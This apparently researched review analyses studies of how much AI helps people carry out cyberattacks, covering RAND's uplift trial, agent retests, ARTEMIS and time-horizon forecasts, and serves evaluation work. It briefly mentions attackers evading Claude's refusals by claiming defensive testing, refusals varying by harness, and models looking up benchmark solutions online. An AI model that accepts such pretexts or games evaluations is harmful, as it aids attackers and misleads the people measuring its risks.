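Incident reports such as Anthropic's show that attackers use AI, but not how well the same people would have done without it. To measure how much AI helps, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned an experiment from RAND. RAND set hacking challenges for 157 people, gave half of them AI chatbots, and found no clear improvement in how many completed a whole attack. Four weeks after publishing this result, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved all the challenges with very little human help. The two findings are compatible because the trial tested people using chatbots from 2025, while the later work tested an agent from 2026.

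### Why uplift needs a control group

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from AI, beyond what conventional tools already allow. It is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot manage to break into a test machine. Readers can't work out the uplift from that figure alone, because it also depends on how many people could do it without the chatbot. The uplift is 60 percentage points if nobody could, and zero if 60% could also do it with a search engine and published exploit code.

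A control group working without AI provides the missing rate, and the experimenters assign people to it at random. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't, but with enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) reports a study with no control group. One of the two researchers, a student with no hacking experience but about six years' experience of running computer systems, used an AI agent on five challenges from Austria's national contest. The researchers compared the results with a survey of 29 people who had tried the same contest, and sensibly ran no significance tests on a single case. The study is a useful account of learning with AI, but it does not show how the student would have done without the agent.

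### The trial and its results

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the RAND trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on challenges covering network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through an attack from start to finish.

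The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a person still had to carry out the attack.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

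Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced differences of that size. The differences in speed were also not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers within them. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the AI group's average and hide some of the gain in speed.

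AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that the chatbots gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than a steady advantage at every step. That would matter for attacks in which getting started is the main obstacle, but would be less useful to someone who gets stuck near the end.

Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) had to follow up three or more times. So the trial measured products with their safeguards on, as ordinary users get them. Attackers who know how to avoid refusals might gain more from the same models. The operators in Anthropic's espionage case, for example, told Claude that they were doing defensive testing.

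### What a trial of this size could detect

RAND's summary of the trial gives no confidence intervals and no group sizes for the skill tiers, but the total is enough for a rough calculation. The standard error measures how much the gap between two groups would typically vary by chance if RAND repeated the trial with new people:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those groups. By convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, because a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would miss the threshold half the time.

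If 30% of people complete the easiest chain without AI, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect with all 157 participants, split into groups of 78 and 79, is about 22 percentage points, a rise from 30% to 52%. If half the participants were novices, each group would have about 39 of them. AI would then have to double their success rate, from 30% to 60%, for the trial to have 80% power.

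The same assumptions put a 95% confidence interval around the 18-point gain for novices:

standard error = √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 39] ≈ 0.109

interval = 18 ± 1.96 × 10.9 ≈ −3 to 39 percentage points

This range includes both no effect and AI more than doubling the number of novices who succeed. If the true effect were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would miss it about six times in ten. RAND would have needed about 220 novices to detect it with 80% power.

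The insignificant result therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect. A true gain of 18 points would mean 60% more successful novices, which a government would want to know about. But the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more than technical people. If there were as many technical participants as novices, and their success rate rose from 50% to 55%, the interval for the difference between the two groups' gains would run from about −18 to 44 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this evidence "limited".

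The harder chains provide better evidence about success rates than about uplift. If none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the exact 95% upper limit on their true success rate would be about 5%. The trial is fairly good evidence that people like these, with 2025 chatbots and eight hours, would rarely complete such an attack. It can't show whether AI raised their chances from, say, 1% to 3%, which would triple the number of successful attackers.

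A biology trial of nearly the same size had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

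Smaller studies can detect an effect if they measure progress in finer steps, because an all-or-nothing score misses partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested only 38 novices but collected 101 attempts at eight simple hacking tasks. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

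That result is still fragile. When Che and colleagues instead combined the effects task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no difference, so this analysis was inconclusive. The tasks were also meant to be feasible for beginners, and completing an extra step on one of them is far from completing an attack on a company. The two studies are fairly consistent, since RAND also saw its strongest gains among novices early in a task.

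### The retest four weeks later

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. On 25 June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

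The models were newer than those in the trial, and they now worked as agents. With a chatbot, a novice has to type each command, understand the error message and decide what to try next. Claude Code does all of this itself. To separate the effects of the two changes, RAND would need to test the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. Google's work on Meta's benchmark had already shown how much tools and feedback can improve the same model's results.

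The retest had no new human participants, so "within reach of novices" is an inference. It assumes that a beginner could install Claude Code, write an adequate prompt and recover when the agent stalls. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still daunt some people, but they expect chatbots to help with that too.

The inference is reasonable for these challenges. If almost no one can finish a hard chain unaided and an agent reliably can, uplift depends mainly on how many people can operate the agent. If 70% of novices could get it running and it then succeeded every time, the uplift would be close to 70 percentage points, large enough to detect even in a small trial.

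A flaw in the retest could also have made some solves look easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model exploit the progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They present this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly cleaned up after an attack. It also means that at least one run did not start from an untouched machine, so its time and cost may be too low for a fresh target.

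No defenders were active during the retest. A real security team might spot the agent's scans and disconnect it, and defenders can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that tests need active defenders because models were becoming too capable for passive targets. OpenAI's models have since solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest passive range.

RAND's two reports also show that evidence can be out of date by the time it is published. The trial used models available by August 2025, ended in January 2026 and was published in late May. The retest describes AI capabilities as of April. The trial report no longer described current risk when it appeared, though it remains sound evidence about the chatbots it tested.

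Researchers have since found a similar problem in the biology trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials for one task but only 12 had then succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The reanalysis can't show how many more people would succeed with a newer model, but it weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill was the main barrier.

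### Agents and professionals on a live network

A study from December 2025 suggests that the chatbot format limited the models' performance in RAND's trial. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers, led from Stanford University, also built an agent scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

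The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two versions. A1 used GPT-5 throughout, while A2 used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, of which only the first ten counted. Every valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical skill it required. These are seven of the 15 entries in the ranking:

| Place | Entrant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
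|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional P1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS A2 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional P2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional P4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS A1 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 was also one of the chatbots in RAND's trial. With the ARTEMIS scaffold it beat half the professionals, but with a simpler one, CyAgent, it came last. This shows that the 2025 models could do much more than people got them to do in a chat window. The tasks differed from RAND's, though, so it doesn't prove that RAND's participants would have done better with agents.

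Refusals also depended on the set-up. Claude Code refused to take part when it ran Claude Sonnet 4, but A2 used the same model without a refusal. RAND's count of refusals therefore applies to the chatbots and prompts in its trial, and the same models could refuse more or less often in another set-up.

The ranking depends on how the researchers weighted the points. On severity alone, P4 would have come first and A2 second. On complexity alone, A2 would have come third. P1 had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start. Lin and colleagues say that with only ten people, they could not run hypothesis tests with enough power. "Outperformed nine of ten professionals" therefore describes one contest and is a poor estimate of how agents compare with professionals in general.

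The abstract gives an equally favourable impression of cost by combining results from different versions of ARTEMIS. It reports that ARTEMIS came second overall and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second, A2, cost $59 an hour, while the $18 version, A1, came seventh.

The way the team developed its scaffold could have inflated the agents' results. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version after analysing how P2, one of the strongest participants, had attacked the network. If that version was A2, its designers had already studied a strong attack on the same target. OpenAI also supported the work with an unrestricted gift. The team released ARTEMIS and a list of the findings, so outsiders can check more of this study than of most company tests, though they can't rerun the contest on the live network.

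Other conditions made the agents look weaker. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a web-based remote console. ARTEMIS missed this route because it struggled with graphical interfaces. When researchers gave A1 hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could exploit the flaws but had trouble recognising where to look. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers could not load its login page.

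The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. So, like RAND's retest, the study can't show whether an agent would succeed against defenders who were trying to stop it.

### Teams that chose to use AI

ARTEMIS compared agents with people, which gives a human baseline but not an estimate of uplift, meaning how much AI helps people. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and sells security training, compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 offered 36 challenges over 72 hours. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* calls the result the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind, but the teams chose whether to enter with AI agents. Teams able to set up an agent may have been more skilled or more committed from the start.

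The briefing gives several measures of AI's advantage, which differ mainly because they count different teams. The rows marked "calculated" apply Hack The Box's figures to another group of teams.

| Measure | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge, of all registered teams (calculated) | 87 of 156 (56%) | 441 of 1,337 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Solved at least one, of teams that attempted any | 87 of 120 (73%) | 441 of 958 (46%) | 1.6 |
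| Average share of challenges solved, teams with at least one solve | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Average share of challenges solved, teams that attempted any (calculated) | about 20% | about 7% | about 2.7 |
| Average of the ratios for each challenge, teams that attempted any | – | – | 3.2 |

Hack The Box reports that 73.3% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, but 87 out of 120 is 72.5%. A more important discrepancy is that 27% for AI teams against 16% for human-only teams gives a smaller ratio than the other multiples. Those two percentages leave out every team that solved nothing, which removes more than half of the active human-only teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams. Including those teams raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 2.7.

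The figure rises from 2.7 to 3.2 because Hack The Box averages the ratios for individual challenges. In a contest with two challenges, for example, 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams might solve the easy one, a ratio of 1.5, while 5% and 1% solve the hard one, a ratio of 5. The average ratio would be 3.25, but AI teams would have solved 32.5% of the challenges overall and human teams 20.5%, a ratio of only 1.6. Hack The Box averages the ratios to stop popular challenges from dominating, which is legitimate, but readers can easily misread "3.2x" as 3.2 times as many solutions.

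AI's advantage shrank to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. If that means the top 5% of each group, the figure comes from only six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved a challenge, AI teams were 43% faster by median time, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. A few very slow AI teams could raise the mean without changing the median, but the article doesn't specify which average it used. Either way, NeuroGrid is good evidence that teams with AI did better in that contest, but weak evidence of how much of the difference AI caused.

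### What makes uplift trials hard

Random assignment solves NeuroGrid's main problem but leaves many others. In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running them, for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Only one of the practitioners worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. RAND's trial was therefore larger than most, and low statistical power is probably common. Three of the studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

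Some of the problems make AI look less helpful than it is. Members of the control group can open a chatbot on their phones, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug during a medical trial. Suppose AI raises success from 30% to 50%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 35%, and the trial measures an uplift of 15 points instead of 20. Practitioners suggested locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating.

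Inexperience with AI has a similar effect. The practitioner from the AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A criminal can spend six months learning, whereas RAND's participants had eight hours.

Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Participants know whether they have AI, so those who have it may try harder and those without it may give up early. RAND's "onboarding" effect may therefore be partly due to motivation. Whether that counts as an error depends on the question being asked, since real attackers also know they are using AI, and confidence may be part of how it helps them.

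The model can change during a trial. One practitioner working on a cybersecurity study noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version. A five-month trial like RAND's risks averaging results over several versions of a product under one name. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version until the trial ends.

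A trial also differs from a real attack. Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they study volunteers with different skills and motives. The same practitioner worried about whether the simulated networks were realistic and asked, if they weren't, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

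Trials are also hard to repeat. A benchmark can be ready for a new model within hours, but a new trial needs new people, because the earlier participants have already seen the tasks. Choosing a control group also becomes harder as AI is built into ordinary search engines and programming tools. A group with no AI is easy to define but may no longer reflect how attackers would really work, while a group with ordinary tools already has some AI.

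Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report uplift. This requirement would make slow and underpowered trials a bigger problem. Practitioners proposed shared libraries of tasks, scores for partial progress, and studies that use the staggered release of new products. If a company gives a product to some users a few weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers can compare the two groups without running a separate trial. This method suits everyday uses of AI better than hacking, because few companies would want to release a dangerous capability to measure it.

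RAND's retest suggests an easier precaution, which is to run a trial's tasks again with the newest agents before publishing it. If the agents failed, that would not prove that the trial still applied, since people working with newer models might succeed where either would fail alone. But when an agent solves in an hour what participants could not finish in eight, readers need to know that when the trial's result is published, not four weeks later.

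## Time horizons: how fast AI hacking ability is growing

A newer AI agent surpassed the results of RAND's trial within four weeks of publication, so anyone who relies on such tests also needs to know how fast the models are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. In early 2026, AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, each estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks had been doubling about every five or six months. The evidence for rapid growth is good, but the horizon estimates are much less certain. A single change to the test more than tripled one of them.

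### How to calculate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the method for software engineering. Kwa, West and colleagues described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average out at two hours.
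2. Run each AI model on the same tasks and record its successes and failures.
3. For each model, fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates, fit a straight line to the logarithms, and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

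The curve in step 3 is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of three hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is then 65% on a 90-minute task and 35% on a six-hour task. To get the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

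80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 ÷ β) = 3 hours × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 36 minutes

The same model therefore has a horizon of three hours at one threshold and 36 minutes at the other, so horizons at different thresholds can't be compared directly. The growth rates of those horizons can still be compared, as long as β stays about the same from model to model.

The line in step 5 is:

log₂ h = a + b × release date in months

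doubling time = 1 ÷ b

If the best horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that a three-hour horizon means a model can replace three hours of human labour at the stated success rate, and that the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Readers often mistake the horizon for the length of time the model can work unattended.

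### AISI's estimates and the limit of its tasks

AISI applies the method to its own suite of self-contained hacking tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. The main results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are 80% horizons. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
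|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The February estimate covers models released since late 2024, when companies began offering reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

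To check whether the February result depended on any one model, AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out each model in turn. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range understates the real uncertainty, because an error in the task times would affect every calculation.

The suite also lacks tasks hard enough to measure the horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 precisely. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A logistic curve can locate a horizon only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer. When the model hardly fails, a very long horizon fits the data about as well as a moderately long one.

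Six tasks are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all hacking tasks of that length, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval. The results are good evidence that the two models beat the earlier trend but can't show by how much.

AISI has since published more results but no new doubling time for these tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 tasks from the suite to measure how far open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones. In December, AISI described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", citing the two OpenAI models that solved its Zero Energy range. Their success is strong evidence that progress continued, but success on one range isn't enough to calculate a doubling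 time.

### Lyptus Research and its 2025 precursor

Lyptus used seven public benchmarks, including Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and CVE-Bench. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for the study's 291 tasks. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. Time horizons doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

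The slower rate depends heavily on a few old models. Clark lists only three from before 2024 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a starting horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2. GPT-5.3 Codex, released roughly 75 months later, has a horizon of 3.1 hours. That is about 8.5 doublings, or one every 8.8 months on average. The fitted doubling time is longer, at 9.8 months, because the newest models lie above the fitted line.

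The faster rate is a better guide to the near future because it is based on models more like the ones in use now. But it covers a shorter period, and analysts who choose a starting date after noticing that a trend has steepened tend to exaggerate the change.

The study grew out of a hobby project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which the software engineer Sean Peters published in mid-2025. The project applied METR's method to five benchmarks. Peters paid for the tests himself and could afford only one attempt per task. The best models had a horizon of about six minutes, and horizons doubled about every five months.

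| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 | AISI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, from seven benchmarks | AISI's own suite |
| Human times | Mostly estimated, largely with AI help | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Limit on each hacking challenge | 15 or 25 tool calls | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
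| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Recent doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |

Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.1 hours is 31 times Peters's six minutes, a difference of almost five doublings. The newest model in Peters's study came out in June 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If the two studies measured the same thing, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and the limits on each attempt. A chart that took its 2025 point from one study and its 2026 point from the other would greatly exaggerate the growth.

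### Errors in the human times

Peters's times for the hardest tasks were probably too short. For Cybench, Peters mostly used "first blood" times, which record how long the first team in the original contest took to solve each challenge. The first solvers were some of the best players in the world, often working in teams. When a reader objected that a typical expert would need longer, Peters (2025) agreed and said this could explain much of the gap between the six-minute horizon and METR's horizon of about an hour for software tasks. The estimates for two other benchmarks also used the Cybench times as a reference.

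An error like this changes the horizon but may not affect the doubling time. If every task takes five times as long as the researchers assumed, every model's true horizon is five times as long as reported. On a logarithmic scale, correcting the error moves the whole line up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. This helps explain how Peters could use such rough time estimates and still get a doubling time close to the later ones.

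The doubling time does change if the error grows with the length of the task. Experts can considerably misjudge how long such tasks take. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, estimated that its tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who completed them took more than 18. Part of the gap arose because the benchmark's rules kept analysts from working as they usually do, so the figure may not apply to hacking.

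Suppose experts made the same underestimate on long hacking tasks but judged short ones correctly. A horizon that appeared to grow from 15 minutes to three hours would really have grown to 4.3 hours. At the published doubling time of 5.7 months, the apparent growth would take about 20 months. The real doubling time over that period would be 5.0 months, so the published rate would be slightly too slow. If experts overestimated the long tasks, the published rate would be too fast.

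Timing people is better than asking experts to guess, but METR's times are biased low because it averages only the successful attempts. If two of four experts finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. People are most likely to abandon hard tasks, so the times for those tasks may be the most understated. AISI has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, and those tasks largely determine the time horizons of the best models.

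Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal steps on the chart might not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

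Hacking tasks might have a similar flat stretch. If they do, horizons would have risen sharply as models passed through it, without a matching rise in ability. AISI's 16-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls within the range that was flat for software, so this possibility is worth checking before drawing strong conclusions from the growth in 2025.

### Why researchers keep the human baselines

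Despite these faults, AISI still uses human completion times to measure difficulty because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. Researchers could instead score difficulty by how often models fail a task, but that wouldn't show how models compare with people.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' performance on tasks to predict how long they would take humans. This could save a lot of expert labour, but the predictions still have to be calibrated on tasks that humans have been timed on, and for these it uses METR's data. On Cybench it leaves out every task that no model solved, because it can't estimate their difficulty reliably, yet these are the tasks forecasters most need to know about.

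Human time is also easy to explain. In a follow-up note, Peters argues that a policymaker who hears that models can sustain "a 6-minute offensive task half the time" understands what that means and can ask when models will manage an hour or a day. An abstract ability score doesn't prompt such questions. But hours sound more precise than they are, and a policymaker who hears "three hours" is unlikely to ask who timed the tasks or how many tokens the model could use.

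### How the token budget changes the horizon

AISI and Lyptus both limit the tokens a model can use on each task. AISI set its cap at 2.5 million to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Lyptus tested the effect of its own cap by rerunning the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. As The Decoder reports, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The equivalent in months of progress is:

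number of doublings = log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.76

1.76 × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

A larger budget therefore lengthened the same model's time horizon by about as much as ten months of new releases would at the recent rate, or 17 months at the slower one. By comparison, METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which equals less than two months of growth if horizons double every 5.7 months.

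Some of the gain from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may be luck. The model got a second try only at the tasks it had failed, and it might have solved some of them even with the old budget of 2 million tokens. If β were 0.6 and the two attempts were independent, a second try with that budget would raise the horizon from 3.1 to about 8.6 hours. Real attempts are far from independent, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The second try therefore raised the horizon by less than this calculation suggests, but separating its effect from that of the extra tokens would require rerunning the failures at 2 million tokens as well.

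The 10.5-hour estimate may also be longer than any task Lyptus used. An anonymous online summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives a range of task lengths for each benchmark, and none goes above 6.8 hours. If those are the full ranges, the estimate comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task.

Independent evidence indicates that extra tokens help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator could get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without any special skill.

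A fixed token cap can also distort the growth rate. AISI has found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a cap of 2 or 2.5 million tokens holds back the newest models most. This makes progress look slower than it is for an attacker who can pay for more. Lyptus also thinks it is still underestimating the rate. Retesting several generations of models at the larger budget would fix this. Adding the 10.5-hour result to a chart where every other model had 2 million tokens would create a jump that came from the larger budget rather than a new model.

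Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the time horizons themselves. When AISI matched open-weight models with the closed models that performed most like them, it got the same matches with 50 million tokens per task as with 2.5 million.

### Projecting the horizon forward

To extrapolate, multiply the current horizon by the number of doublings expected:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

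Starting from GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon of 3.1 hours, doubling every 5.7 months would give a horizon of about 13 hours after a year (3.1 × 2^(12 ÷ 5.7)). Doubling every 9.8 months would give about 7 hours. The next table adds a second year and the horizon from the larger token budget, assuming it grows at the same rates.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
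| 3.1 hours | 9.8 months | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| 3.1 hours | 5.7 months | 13 hours | 57 hours |
| 10.5 hours | 9.8 months | 25 hours | 57 hours |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 45 hours | 194 hours |

The choice of token budget affects a one-year forecast more than the choice of doubling time does. The budget changes the result by a factor of 3.4, and the doubling time changes it by a factor of 1.8. The two choices matter equally at two years, and the doubling time matters more after that.

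The arithmetic is sometimes wrong too. Peters wrote that a six-minute horizon doubling every five months could reach a full week in a little over five years. A 168-hour week is 1,680 times as long as six minutes, so reaching it would take 10.7 doublings, or about four and a half years. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take about three and a half years.

All of these projections assume that the trend continues and that longer tasks get harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect the second assumption to hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested. The relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten again, in which case horizons would increase sharply with little improvement in the models, or it could steepen.

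Events in 2026 suggest that the lower projections were underestimates. Within months of the Lyptus study, a version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. One task can't establish a horizon, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, but the result shows that the 7-hour projection for early 2027 was not a ceiling on what AI could do.

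A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean a model could carry out a long intrusion, either. The tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic check for success, and no security team interrupts the model. A 13-hour horizon would mean even odds of success on 13-hour tasks of this kind, which doesn't imply even odds on 13 hours' work inside a defended bank.

### How independent the estimates are

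The doubling times of about 5, 5.7 and 4.7 months amount to fewer than three independent confirmations of the same result, because the Lyptus study is best treated as an improved version of Peters's 2025 study. In the follow-up note, Peters and Jack Payne announced that they would extend the 2025 study by adding CVE-Bench and CyberGym, running each task several times and paying a professional to estimate task times. The seven benchmarks in the Lyptus study are Peters's original five plus those two.

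Because the studies share benchmarks, they also share the benchmarks' faults. Solutions to the capture-the-flag challenges are public, and Peters caught models searching the web for them before restricting their access. If models have also learned these solutions in training, their measured horizons would be too long, and if newer models have learned more of them, the doubling time would look too short.

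AISI's estimate is more independent because it uses different tasks. AISI also compared its result with METR's software engineering data, which gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for models since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. An error in one set of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the rapid growth. But AISI, Lyptus and METR all use the same basic method and mostly test models from the same companies, so a flaw in the method could affect all three results in the same way.

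One part of Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is relevant to that risk. Their model estimates each AI system's ability on an abstract scale before converting it into human time. When they rescaled those abilities to fit METR's chart, the points nearly matched METR's. The steady rise therefore doesn't depend on the exact conversion into hours, although the ability estimates come from the same tasks and test results.

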